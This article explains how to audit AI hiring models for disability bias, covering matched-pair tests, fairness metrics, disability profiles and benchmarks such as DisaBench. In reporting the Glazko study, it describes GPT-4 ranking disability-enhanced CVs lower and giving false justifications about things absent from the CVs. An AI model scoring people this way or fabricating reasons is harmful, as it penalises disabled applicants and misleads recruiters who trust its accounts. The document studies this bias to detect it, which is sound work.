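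Some disability signals are also qualifications. Leading a disability organisation shows leadership, for example, so a model can correctly raise an applicant's score for it. If the achievement is relevant to the job, the score should rise rather than stay the same. Otherwise, it should at least not fall.

A model can treat disabled applicants unfairly without lowering their scores, though. Suppose a base application scores 70. It scores 76 with a general leadership award but only 71 with an equivalent award from a disability organisation. The disabled applicant gains one point for an achievement that earns another applicant six. The auditor can detect this by including the general award as a placebo signal, which is an added item of the same kind and length that has nothing to do with disability. If the two awards are equally relevant to the job, the two scores should be equal.

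A loss of rank can also be an ordinary mistake. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models in the tests by Castleman and colleagues, picked the more qualified candidate in 96% of the pairs where one was clearly stronger. A suite should include some of these pairs with no disability in either application, to measure how often the model makes such mistakes.

#### Equal scores after allowing for an accommodation

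This result applies when a disability has lowered something the model scores, and an accommodation would remove the disadvantage without removing anything the job requires. For Daniel's test time, for example, the auditor works out what his record would have been on an accessible test and expects the model to give him the score appropriate to that record.

The size of the adjustment will often be uncertain. Suppose the recorded sessions show only that the screen reader adds between 10 and 20 minutes. Daniel's adjusted time is then between 25 and 35 minutes, and the model's formula gives a score between 0.755 and 0.805. His actual score of 0.705 is below this range, so the model fails whatever the true adjustment is. If his score had been 0.77, the auditor would need better timings to decide whether the model fails.

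Some applicants need an accommodation other than extra time. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, discuss software that scores video interviews and may mistake a speech impairment for the speech patterns of weaker candidates. They suggest that an employer might reweight or discount the software's score for applicants with speech impairments. An auditor could then expect two people who gave equally good answers to receive equal results, even if the software scored them differently.

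The auditor should not expect equal scores if no accommodation would let the applicant do an essential part of the job. The auditor should have evidence for this from people who do the work, because employers may wrongly assume that someone with a given disability cannot do a task.

### The difficulty of finding a fair metric

Individual fairness requires a metric of how similar two people are, and critics object that finding a fair metric is as hard as making a fair decision. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) argues that anyone who had an objective similarity metric could use it to select people directly, which would make the scoring procedure unnecessary. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the similarity of two people as an "essentially contested construct", with several competing meanings that depend on context.

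Fleisher illustrates this with two imaginary universities. One adds points to Black applicants' test scores because of possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so it treats a Black applicant with 1250 and a white applicant with 1400 as similar. The other favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Each university can satisfy the formula by choosing a suitable metric. Distinguishing the acceptable policy from the unacceptable one requires a moral judgement that the formula doesn't provide. Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always combine the values at stake.

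Dwork and colleagues agree that justifying the metric is among the hardest parts of their approach. They reply that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, and that making these public would be an improvement. They add that a metric does not have to determine who gets selected. Two advertisers could use the same metric of creditworthiness, one to find people with good credit and the other to find people with poor credit. This second point is weaker for hiring, where nearly all employers want the best-qualified applicants and a good measure of similarity comes close to a ranking.

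Other researchers have tried to learn the metric from people's judgements. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a fair-minded expert who mostly answers questions such as "Is applicant A more like B or C?" These are easier than questions about exact distances, of which the method needs only a few. The method also uses the fact that a metric can safely understate distances. If the expert places two applicants 0.3 and 0.5 from the same reference person, the applicants must be at least 0.2 apart. A model that is fair with the distance set at 0.2 is also fair if the true distance is larger. Understating distances helps someone building a model more than an auditor, who may fail a fair model as a result.

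Ilvento's main method assumes that the expert's answers are consistent. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only the easier questions and allow for mistakes, which they assume are more common when the two distances are close. In their model of the expert's answers, if the squared distances from A to B and from A to C are 2 and 1, the expert correctly names C as the closer match about 73% of the time. In their experiments, making a model fair under the learned metric also made it similarly fair under the true one.

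Fleisher warns that prejudices shared by human judges don't average out over many answers the way random mistakes do. If most of the experts think that an employment gap caused by depression makes an applicant different from someone who spent the same months travelling, asking more experts will make the metric more precise without correcting that error.

An audit suite needs far less than a complete metric, which would give the distance between any two people. In most of the suite's pairs, the two applicants can have a distance of zero, or one can be at least as good as the other in every relevant respect and better in at least one. For these pairs, the auditor doesn't have to decide how many years of experience a better reference is worth.

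The auditor must still decide which attributes are relevant, but can state that decision separately for each test so that an employer or a disabled applicant can dispute it. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several. Group measures are a useful check on it because they can reveal bias in the similarity metric.

### Equal treatment and accommodation

Binns and Kirkham raise the other main objection, that equal treatment is the wrong standard for disability. They quote a 2004 statement by Britain's then-highest court that disability discrimination law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment."

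They argue in part that the same feature can mean different things for different people. Some lenders have found through their models that applicants who capitalise words correctly are more likely to repay their loans. For someone with dyslexia, capitalisation may have nothing to do with repayment, so a model that treats all applicants identically could misjudge those with dyslexia.

This is a strong objection to a suite made up entirely of "no change" tests. If an employer corrects Daniel's time, his score rises from 0.705 to 0.78. An auditor who compares him with a sighted applicant who also took 45 minutes will find that Daniel scores higher and may report the correction as bias, even though the uncorrected model, which penalised him, would have passed the same test.

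The objection is weaker against individual fairness itself, because the formula limits differences in outcome between applicants who are similar according to the metric. The metric can take accommodation into account, so applicants with identical records need not get equal outcomes. Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow adjusted metrics, and compare them to adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. If the metric uses adjusted time, Daniel's match is Ruth, and individual fairness requires the correction that gives them equal scores.

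A standard correction will still be too small for some people and too large for others. Using one in live hiring also requires knowing which applicants need it, and some will not want to disclose that.

Individual fairness also applies in both directions, so a model that scored Daniel well above Ruth would fail. Binns and Kirkham point out that under UK law, treating disabled people more favourably is not direct discrimination against others. An auditor who takes the same view can define the expected result so that the model fails only if the disabled applicant does worse. Gains are still worth recording, because averaging them with losses can make a model look even-handed when it favours some disabled applicants and penalises others.

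## Choosing the disability profiles with disabled people

The auditor now has to choose a disability profile for each test applicant. The profile describes the disability, its effects and severity, any accommodation, and how the disability appears in the application. The auditor can start from an existing list of disabilities, but each available list leaves out different people.

### Lists by diagnosis, function and self-identification

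*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera et al., 2025) uses nine categories based largely on diagnosis: vision, hearing, speech and mobility impairments, neurological disorders, genetic and developmental disorders, learning disorders, mental health conditions, and a category for autism and ADHD. The list is a useful checklist, but diabetes, cancer and heart disease have no clear place in it. It also puts a screen-reader user and a magnifier user in the same category, although a timed test may affect them very differently.

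Other lists start from what people have difficulty doing. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) covers impairments, limits on activities and restrictions on taking part in society, and treats the environment as part of the explanation for them. *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability* (Rennane and Morris, 2025) gives the example of someone with limited mobility who can take part fully in a Zoom call but not in a meeting up a flight of stairs. A profile needs this kind of detail, but the ICF is very large and doesn't tell an auditor which few dozen cases to pick.

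The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which designs survey questions for international use, reduced the ICF to six questions about seeing, hearing, walking, remembering or concentrating, self-care and communicating. People count as disabled if they have "a lot of difficulty" with at least one of these or cannot do it at all. According to the Washington Group's *WG Short Set on Functioning (WG-SS)*, the questions cover most, but not all, people with limitations in basic actions.

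In the 2023 US survey that Rennane and Morris analysed, about 10% of adults met the Washington Group threshold, and another 11% considered themselves disabled but did not meet it. More than half of this second group reported a physical disability. Rennane and Morris suggest that the Washington Group questions may miss people with back problems, chronic fatigue, or conditions that come and go. Saito and Imahashi (2026) report in *The Washington Group Short Set of Functioning* that many people in Japan with an official disability certificate or an intractable disease also fall outside the definition.

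Disability questions are particularly poor at identifying people with mental illness. Hall, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Undercounts of people with serious mental illness*, studied 263 Americans with major depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia-type conditions. The three questions meant to identify people with such conditions missed 58% of them, although all 263 had already reported a condition that affected their daily activities or required special equipment. One likely reason is that the questions set no time frame, so people generally describe their current state, as the Washington Group (2020) acknowledges. Someone between episodes of depression may therefore report no difficulty, even though US law still counts the condition as a disability if it would substantially limit a major life activity when active.

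Employers' self-identification forms cover more conditions but record less about them. Until recently, many US federal contractors had to give applicants and employees the *Voluntary Self-Identification of Disability* form (2024) from OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees contractors' employment practices. It gives 22 examples of disabilities, including diabetes, cancer, disfigurement and short stature, but not speech disorders such as stammering. The only answers are yes, no and "I do not want to answer", so the records can't distinguish a wheelchair user from someone with coeliac disease.

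They also miss people who keep a disability private. OFCCP retired the form in *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) because it now considers the question illegal under the ADA. The change took effect on September 21, 2026, according to *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026). An auditor can still use the 22 examples as a checklist.

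The table shows how the lists would treat four invented accountants.

| Applicant | Nine categories | Washington Group questions | Federal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, uses a screen reader | Vision | Counted | Yes |
| Has lupus, currently in a good month | No clear category | Probably not counted | Yes |
| Stammers | Speech | Counted only if communicating is very difficult | Yes, if the applicant thinks it qualifies |
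| Recovered from depression two years ago | Mental health | Probably not counted | Yes, as a past disability |

The right list depends on what the system receives. A model that reads résumés may respond to the word "schizophrenia" regardless of what the applicant can do, so an auditor testing résumés should vary the diagnosis. The result of a timed test depends on what people do, so function matters more than diagnosis. Even then, the six questions are a poor guide, because they cover walking but don't directly cover using a mouse. The auditor should start from the routes already found in the system, note which disabilities affect each one, and then use the lists to check for omissions.

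### What each profile specifies

Suppose one of the test applicants is an accountant with multiple sclerosis. Her profile might look like this:

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Type and effects | Fatigue and numb fingers, which make a mouse hard to use |
| Visibility | Not noticeable on video, but her résumé lists volunteering for a multiple sclerosis charity |
| Severity | Without breaks, she answers 12 of the 20 test questions before she has to stop |
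| Fluctuation | Symptoms last for several weeks at a time and are present on the day of the test |
| Accommodation | She asked for breaks, but the test software can't pause |
| Other disabilities | Depression, which medication controls |
| Gender and race | Black woman |

A profile should describe severity by its effect on the task, because an auditor can't tell from "moderate multiple sclerosis" how many questions the candidate can answer. If the condition fluctuates, it also helps to write a second version of the profile in which the candidate takes the test during a good month. If the system recommends her in one month and rejects her in the other, the result depends on when the employer advertised the job.

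People with multiple disabilities need separate profiles because the effects of their disabilities don't simply add together. Captions help many deaf applicants and spoken instructions help many blind ones, but a deafblind applicant may need a braille display instead.

Gender, race and caste can change how a model responds to a disability. Phutane and colleagues combined disability with such attributes in 47 profiles. An auditor should choose these combinations deliberately, because existing datasets underrepresent some groups. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 190 datasets collected from disabled and older people and found too few women and girls in the autism data, which matches known gaps in diagnosis. Copying those proportions would make most of the autistic applicants in a test suite male.

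### Covering combinations with fewer profiles

The number of possible profiles grows quickly. Suppose a suite varies four things, each with three values:

- disability: blindness, hand tremor or depression
- accommodation: granted, refused or not requested
- how the disability shows: stated, indirect or not at all
- gender: woman, man or non-binary

That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Nine profiles are enough to include every pair of values at least once:

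| Profile | Disability | Accommodation | How it shows | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blindness | Granted | Stated | Woman |
| 2 | Blindness | Refused | Indirect | Man |
| 3 | Blindness | Not requested | Not at all | Non-binary |
| 4 | Hand tremor | Granted | Indirect | Non-binary |
| 5 | Hand tremor | Refused | Not at all | Woman |
| 6 | Hand tremor | Not requested | Stated | Man |
| 7 | Depression | Granted | Not at all | Man |
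| 8 | Depression | Refused | Stated | Non-binary |
| 9 | Depression | Not requested | Indirect | Woman |

The four columns can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each profile contains six of these pairs, so it takes at least nine profiles to include them all. Software testers call this method pairwise testing, and they have tools that find such sets and leave out impossible combinations.

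The reduction is greater in a larger suite. Eight disabilities, four racial groups, three levels each of severity, accommodation and disclosure, two genders, and a choice between steady and fluctuating symptoms make 3,456 combinations, but 32 profiles are enough to include every pair of characteristics. A model could process all 3,456, but people have to check the profiles first. At five minutes each, that would take 288 hours, compared with less than three hours for 32.

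However, many combinations of three values never appear. The nine profiles above include a blind woman and a blind applicant whose accommodation request was refused, but no blind woman whose request was refused. If the system treats only those women badly, the suite will not detect it. The auditor should ask disabled people which combinations of three or more values matter and add them by hand.

Including a combination of features in a profile doesn't measure the combination's effect. If the system marks down profile 8, the cause could be the depression, the refusal, or the way the model treats non-binary applicants with depression. To find out which, the auditor needs follow-up tests that change one feature at a time. The base application for each profile should keep the profile's gender and race, so that a matched pair still isolates the disability.

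### Starting with outlier individuals

Pairwise testing can only combine values that someone has thought to list. To find the missing ones, Trewin and colleagues suggest that developers identify "outlier" individuals, whose data may look very different from the average, and include them in the team from the start of a project. For speech recognition, an outlier might be someone who stutters or whose speech is slow and slurred. For a medical system that uses height, it might be someone of short stature.

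Some outliers have data that resemble another group's. For example, the screen-reader user's slow answers look like a lack of skill. These cases are especially useful in an audit because the system is likely to misread them.

Trewin and colleagues recommend planning the measurements at this stage too, including expected outcomes for outliers and disability groups. The outliers and other people affected can then help develop the audit's test cases. If an accountant who stammers joins the team for an audit of recorded interviews, she might explain that she sometimes swaps a difficult word for an easier one, so her answers contain odd phrasing as well as pauses. The auditor could then specify that the software should let her finish and should give her answer the same score as an equally good one in more usual wording. An auditor who knew only that stammering causes pauses would have left out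 the scoring requirement.

A case from self-driving cars shows why a general category such as "wheelchair user" may not be enough. Kamikubo and colleagues describe how Jutta Treviranus, one of Trewin's co-authors, found in a simulation that the models would run over someone who propelled a wheelchair backwards. After training on more examples of wheelchair users, the models made the same mistake with greater confidence. A test suite with a dozen wheelchair users who all moved forwards would probably have missed it.

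Trewin and colleagues recommend the method but don't test whether it finds more bias than other methods. Its success also depends on who joins the team. Trewin and colleagues also point out that the only wheelchair user in a neighbourhood is easy to recognise in supposedly anonymous data. An auditor who bases a profile on a real person should therefore change details such as their town and employer, and get their consent before publishing it.

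### How DisaBench involved disabled people

The most detailed recent example of this kind of participation is Microsoft's *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), which tests how language models respond to questions about disability. It covers chatbot answers in areas such as work and healthcare, so its results provide little direct evidence about hiring decisions. But the team had to decide what to test and what counts as a failure, just as a hiring auditor does.

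The team began with five one-hour online workshops, which more than 100 disabled people attended in total. Participants described problems they had met when using AI, while specialists in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) looked for others. Over five working sessions, these problems were then grouped into 12 categories of harm, such as dangerous advice, stereotyping and pity. A category stayed only if the team could observe it in model outputs and disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful.

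The team wrote 175 prompts and gave them to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 responses. Just over half of the prompts tried to provoke a harmful answer. The rest were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. One response to that question suggested touching the hot pan. Two annotators, from a group of four with experience of disability, labelled each response as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. A fifth person settled the disagreements.

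Overall, 23.6% of the responses were labeled harmful. The rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The gap between vision and neurodiversity appeared in all three models. However, the prompts for different disabilities were not matched, so the vision prompts may have been harder to answer safely. Some of the groups were also small.

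The organisers recruited workshop participants through an employee network, which limits how well the results apply to hiring because it would not reach people whom hiring systems had kept out of work. The authors had no direct experience of being deaf or hard of hearing, and relied on workshop participants and published research for that perspective. A hiring auditor should also recruit through disability organisations and job centres, and pay people for their time.

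### What to do when disabled reviewers disagree

The two annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, or 27%. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average here was 0.31, although the annotators agreed on 73% of the responses. Most responses were safe, so two people labelling at random in similar proportions would have agreed about 61% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.31.

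Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest on pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant. Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people genuinely disagree about these harms, since the same instructions produced much better agreement elsewhere. That is plausible, but the figures for single categories are shaky. The figure for pity is based on only 33 responses to 11 prompts.

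The disagreements had a large effect on the final result. Both annotators agreed that about 67 responses were harmful, and the fifth person judged 57 of the disputed ones harmful. Nearly half of the harmful labels depended on this one person, who had expertise in red teaming but no personal experience of disability. The harm rate would have been about 13% if every disputed response had counted as safe and 40% if every one had counted as harmful.

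Reviewers will probably disagree less about expected results in hiring, because most concern scores rather than tone. Few people would dispute that an accountant who uses a wheelchair should get the same score as an equally qualified accountant who doesn't. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about how much extra time is fair, or whether sending applicants who stammer to a separate written interview helps or excludes them.

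An auditor should therefore have at least two people with the relevant disability write each expected result independently before they discuss it. If they agree, the test can be scored as pass or fail. If they still disagree after discussion, the auditor should keep both answers and report the audit's results under each, as with the 13% and 40% above, because letting an outsider decide would hide the disagreement.

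Asking reviewers to compare cases may also help. When the four annotators rated the prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order. Reviewers who can't agree on whether a 10-point drop in score is serious may still agree that it is worse than a delayed reply. Each annotator also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience, so a blind reviewer shouldn't be the only person to review a profile about depression.

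### Profiles generated by language models

A language model can write hundreds of profiles in minutes, at far less cost than a series of workshops. The main risk is that the profiles reflect the model's assumptions about disabled people, which auditors then treat as facts.

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to write social media posts as disabled people and compared them with real Reddit posts by disabled users. The generated posts were much more positive and often left out hardship. The models were also less likely to mention careers when writing as disabled people than as people with no stated disability. Reddit users who write about their disabilities may be looking for support, so their posts could be gloomier than disabled people's lives in general. But that wouldn't explain why the models mentioned careers less often for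 disabled people.

Models can also make disabled people seem worse off than they are. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models answered questionnaires as disabled people and reported less education and lower incomes. This would be a serious flaw in an audit, because if the generated disabled applicants have weaker qualifications, a biased hiring model's low scores will look justified.

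Models may leave out some disabilities. Dash and colleagues asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility, and each model's average answer covered between 44% and 64% of their nine categories. Vision, hearing and mobility came up often, but few models mentioned speech in more than 30% of their answers. The answers had to be fairly short, and newer models may do better. Still, an auditor who asks a model for "a diverse set of disabled applicants" should check which groups are missing.

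Automatic checks don't remove the need for human reviewers. Kim and colleagues ran two automated content filters on their responses, and the filters caught only 1% and 2% of those that people had labelled harmful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, built a detector that scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but the test data contained only 34 such examples. GPT-4 had generated most of the examples in that category from 30 human-written sentences, so the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4's variations on those sentences. Wu and colleagues also interviewed ten caregivers and professionals, but no one with Down syndrome. The interviewees pointed out that tone and interface design can also create stereotypes.

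Profiles written by disabled people take longer to collect than generated ones, and each writer knows some disabilities better than others. Human writing and model generation can be combined if people decide the content first. Wu and colleagues cite research in which the best generated descriptions came when people organised and interpreted the data before a model summarised it. The DisaBench team also limited the model's role, using it to draft 26 of the 175 prompts by adapting an existing prompt to other disabilities. A disability expert then revised each draft.

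For an audit suite, disabled people should supply the effects of the disability, the accommodation and the expected result. A model can then put these into a standard format or produce versions with different names. The person who supplied the details should read the finished profile, because a model might turn "I have to lie down after an hour at a screen" into "I manage my energy carefully", which omits a fact the test needs, that the person has to take a break after an hour.

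## Writing the test applications and checking them

To make a matched pair, the auditor adds a disability signal to a copy of the base application. Audits of racial bias can change only the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, the two applicants in each pair have different names but the same education, employment history, age and gender. No name suggests that someone is deaf or has depression, so a disability audit usually has to add something to the application. The addition may also make the applicant look better qualified or make the résumé longer.

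### Writing the base application

The base application should be strong enough that the model could accept it, but not so strong that the model accepts it whatever the auditor adds. Castleman and colleagues begin with a real job advertisement and list its required and preferred qualifications. Their base résumé has all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They can make a stronger version by adding a preferred qualification, or a weaker one by removing a required one.

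Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, studied how language models respond to signs of ethnic background in résumés. Their 20 base résumés met every mandatory criterion and 80–90% of the desirable ones, which left some room for scores to rise. Even so, most of the nine models they tested shortlisted every applicant, so those models' shortlisting decisions couldn't reveal a penalty. To avoid this problem, it helps to run the base applications through the model and adjust them until they score close to the cutoff. The auditor should do this before adding any disability signals, so that the adjustments can't favour a particular result.

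A base application can also accidentally hint at a disability, for example through an unexplained employment gap or a period of part-time work. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the work history in their résumés and told it to leave out names, pronouns and demographic references. A disability audit needs to exclude more, including references to health charities, special schools and medical leave.

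### Explicit statements, indirect signs and proxies

An explicit statement is the easiest signal to write and the hardest to miss. Wang and colleagues added a short block of personal details to every résumé. The block gave the candidate's gender and race and said that the candidate either "reports a disability" or "reports no disability". Both versions contain the block, so they have almost the same length and layout. But the block doesn't say which disability the candidate has, and few people would write on a résumé that they have none. This signal suits a system that receives answers to a disability question on a form.

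An indirect sign of disability, such as an award or a membership, looks more natural on a résumé but is more ambiguous. A member of a deaf students' association, for example, might be a hearing person training as an interpreter. Studies use different terms for such signs. Castleman and colleagues call an award from a demographic group's association an explicit signal and use "implicit" only for names.

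Adding a proxy for disability, such as an employment gap, can also change the applicant's qualifications. If the auditor cuts eight months out of a six-year career, the applicant loses eight months of experience. The auditor can avoid this by starting the career eight months earlier.

In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Workplace Technology* study, 270 of 323 participants had disclosed their visual impairment during the hiring process. The largest group, 74 people, did so at the interview. Another 59 did so in a cover letter or résumé and 36 on the application form, so only about 29% of all participants disclosed it in documents that a screening model would read. Those who never disclosed it wanted a chance with the employer first, or found nowhere on the application to mention it.

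People often disclose a disability when they need an accommodation. In the Canadian survey by Signal49, about half of respondents disclosed after being asked about accommodations, and 39% did so when they needed one during recruitment. Autistic applicants in the British study *Access to employment* also linked disclosure to adjustments, but some feared that employers would use a diagnosis as an excuse to reject them.

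A suite for a résumé screener should therefore rely mainly on indirect signs, with explicit statements in the cover letters and forms if the system reads those. The base application is also a realistic test case, because many disabled people send applications that don't mention a disability. Some researchers on the GPT-4 study described next had been advised to leave disability-related items off their own CVs.

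### How Glazko and colleagues tested GPT-4

Glazko and colleagues started with the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. It had 49 items and ran to about ten pages of text. They added four items to make an enhanced CV:

- a place among the finalists for a leadership award
- a $2,000 scholarship
- a seat on a student panel, listed under diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI)
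- membership of a national student association

The researchers made six enhanced versions of the CV. In five, the added items each referred to one of depression, autism, blindness, deafness or cerebral palsy, and in the sixth they referred only to "disability". The job was a real student research post at a large American software company, and a recruiter there had already passed the CV's owner through the first screening. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rank each enhanced CV against the original, as an experienced hiring manager would, and then list the pros and cons of both candidates. They ran each comparison ten times.

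They then repeated the trials with a customised GPT, a version of the same model with added written instructions to avoid ableist bias (prejudice against disabled people) and to apply principles of disability justice and DEI.

| Disability in the enhanced CV | Times ranked first by GPT-4 | Times ranked first by the customised GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
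| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

Jennifer Mankoff, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington (2024) that "in a fair world, the enhanced resume should be ranked first every time." GPT-4 ranked it first a quarter of the time, well below the half expected from random choice. When the researchers gave it two identical copies of the original CV, it declared a tie in seven of ten trials and arbitrarily ranked one copy higher in the other three. But it never declared a tie in the 60 disability trials, and significance tests by Glazko and colleagues found a shortfall for autism, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy.

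The researchers collected these results in the winter of 2023, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so the counts are poor evidence about current models. The design is still worth studying because it is easy to copy and has faults that a new suite can avoid.

#### The reasons GPT-4 gave

GPT-4's explanations often read as though the four extra items described the candidate's whole career. The explanations mentioned DEI 290 times for the enhanced CVs and 113 times for the original, although the DEI section had three items in the enhanced CVs and two in the original. They used the words "research", "experience" and "industry" less often for the enhanced CVs, even though the candidate's research and jobs were the same.

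Some of GPT-4's explanations were false. One described the autism CV as having "less emphasis on leadership roles", although it had one more leadership award than the original. Another said the candidate with cerebral palsy had a narrow research focus on "AI for cerebral palsy", which was not in the CV. The explanation for the depression CV referred to "personal challenges" that the CV did not mention, and said these might detract from the technical side of the role.

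GPT-4 listed the pros and cons after ranking the CVs, so they may not be the reasons for the ranking. A false reason can still do harm if a recruiter believes it. An auditor should keep the explanations and check them against the application, but measure bias from the rankings or scores.

### Separating disability from achievement and advocacy

The enhanced CVs differed from the original in more than disability. They contained more achievements, which should have raised their rank, and more advocacy, which a model might treat as irrelevant to a technical job whatever cause it supported. If GPT-4 marked down all advocacy, it could have ranked the enhanced CVs lower even if disability had no effect.

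Glazko and colleagues considered keeping the items in the original CV and removing only the word for the disability. They decided against it because a real applicant who renamed an award might be committing fraud, and because an award open to all students might look more prestigious than one open only to deaf students. By leaving the items out, they tested a choice disabled applicants actually face between listing these achievements and hiding them. The comparison is useful, but it can't show why listing the achievements did harm.

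A placebo signal can serve as a control, for example a scholarship for students from rural areas with the same value as the disability scholarship. To control for advocacy as well, the suite needs a second placebo that involves campaigning on a subject other than disability.

In the earlier example, a general leadership award added six points to an applicant's score, and an equivalent award from a disability organisation added only one. Suppose an award from a tenants' rights campaign adds three. The disability award then adds five fewer points than the general one. Three of those five points are a penalty for campaigning of any kind, and the other two are specific to disability.

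Researchers who study human employers have used placebos like this for years. The Week's *Why gay men don't get job interviews* describes an experiment in which András Tilcsik gave one applicant a stint as treasurer of a gay student organisation and the other the same role in a "progressive and socialist alliance", so that employers who disliked left-wing politics would dislike both. Employers contacted 7.2% of the applicants from the gay organisation and 11.5% of those from the alliance. Emma Mishel describes a similar control in Contexts' *Discrimination against queer-perceived women*, where one applicant had been secretary of an LGBT student group and the other secretary of a different progressive group.

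The choice of control can reverse a finding. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the models preferred one with a neutral section of additional information to one without that section 65% of the time. When the section suggested a particular ethnic background, the models preferred the longer résumé 59% to 63% of the time. An auditor who used only the shorter résumé as a control would conclude that the models favoured every ethnic group, although every group did slightly worse than the neutral version. Chen and Xiao attribute the pattern to a preference for fuller résumés rather than to ethnic bias.

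#### The check with other awards

Glazko and colleagues ran a placebo check. They rewrote the four items to refer to athletes, Seattle or no particular group, and had GPT-4 compare each version with the original CV ten times. The version with no particular group came first in all ten trials, the Seattle version in seven and the athletics version in six. Some of the remaining trials ended in ties.

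GPT-4 therefore didn't penalise every CV with extra items. The athletics and Seattle versions together came first in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 60 for the disability versions. However, the researchers ran this check in spring 2024 on an updated GPT-4. They had done similar tests while planning the study but report counts only for the later ones. The athletics result is also close to that for the blindness version, which came first in five of ten trials. None of the placebos involved advocacy for people who face discrimination, so the check doesn't rule out that GPT-4 penalised such advocacy.

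The differences between disabilities are better evidence on whether a general bias against advocacy explains the rankings. All six enhanced CVs had the same four kinds of item and about the same amount of advocacy, yet the blindness version came first five times and the autism version never did. Such a bias doesn't explain that difference, although with ten trials each, chance could explain some of it.

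The customised GPT's better results are harder to interpret because the model was instructed to review CVs "through the lens of disability justice and diversity". It may have become less prejudiced, or it may have started giving extra credit for advocacy. The researchers report no placebo trials for the customised version, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

#### One CV and one job

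The 60 trials came from only six pairs of documents, all based on the same CV and job. Repeating a comparison ten times shows how consistently the model makes that choice, but not whether it would do the same for another applicant. The CV was also unusual. It was ten pages long, so four items were a small part of it, and it already had a DEI section. The same items on a one-page résumé for an accounting job might have a larger or different effect.

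A suite needs many base applications and more than one wording for each signal. Chen and Xiao wrote two versions of each text, at three levels of strength, for five ethnic groups. With one neutral version, that gives 1 + (5 × 3 × 2) = 31 résumés for each base, and 620 for their 20 bases. If both wordings for a group lead to lower scores, an odd phrase in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

### Checking the suite before using it

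An auditor who finds a fault in the applications after running the audit can't easily tell which results it affected. Five checks catch most of these faults before the audit.

#### Readers recognise the disability

If a model treats both applications in a pair alike, it may be fair, or it may have failed to detect the disability. Chen and Xiao tested detection separately by showing each model a single résumé and asking it to identify the applicant's background. Every model answered correctly every time with the strongest signals, but success rates ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest. A suite made up only of faint signals would therefore test some models much less thoroughly than others.

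The auditor should put the same open question, such as "What do you conclude about this applicant?", to the model under test, in a session separate from the audit, and to about ten people who haven't worked on the suite. Offering a list of disabilities would give the answer away. Suppose six out of ten readers recognise a disability, and a later audit of human recruiters finds an average drop of three points. If recruiters notice the disability as often as the readers did, and those who miss it don't react, the average drop among those who notice is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points.

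Auditors need to be more cautious with models, because a model that can't name the disability may still react to words associated with it. Faint signals are worth keeping if real applicants use them and the auditor reports the results for those signals separately.

#### Readers rate the qualifications as equal

People who know nothing about the audit's purpose should judge whether the two applicants are equally qualified. But these readers may be prejudiced too. If recruiters rate an award for autistic students below an award for rural students, the auditor can't tell whether the award is really less impressive or the recruiters think less of autistic people.

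One solution is to hide which students each award is for. The recruiters see "finalist, national leadership award for ____ students" for both awards, along with the prize money and the number of applicants. If they still rate one award higher, the auditor should change its details until the ratings match.

Readers also find simple mistakes. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their computer-generated pairs by hand and removed four, including some in which a skill had changed in the résumé's summary but nowhere else. They also filtered out pairs in which the stronger and weaker résumés differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed the models' measured accuracy by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

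#### Disabled people find the application realistic

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model adds the demographic signals to finished résumés. This method carries the same risk of stereotypes as generating profiles. The paper suggests having people review a sample or comparing the results with hand-written résumés.

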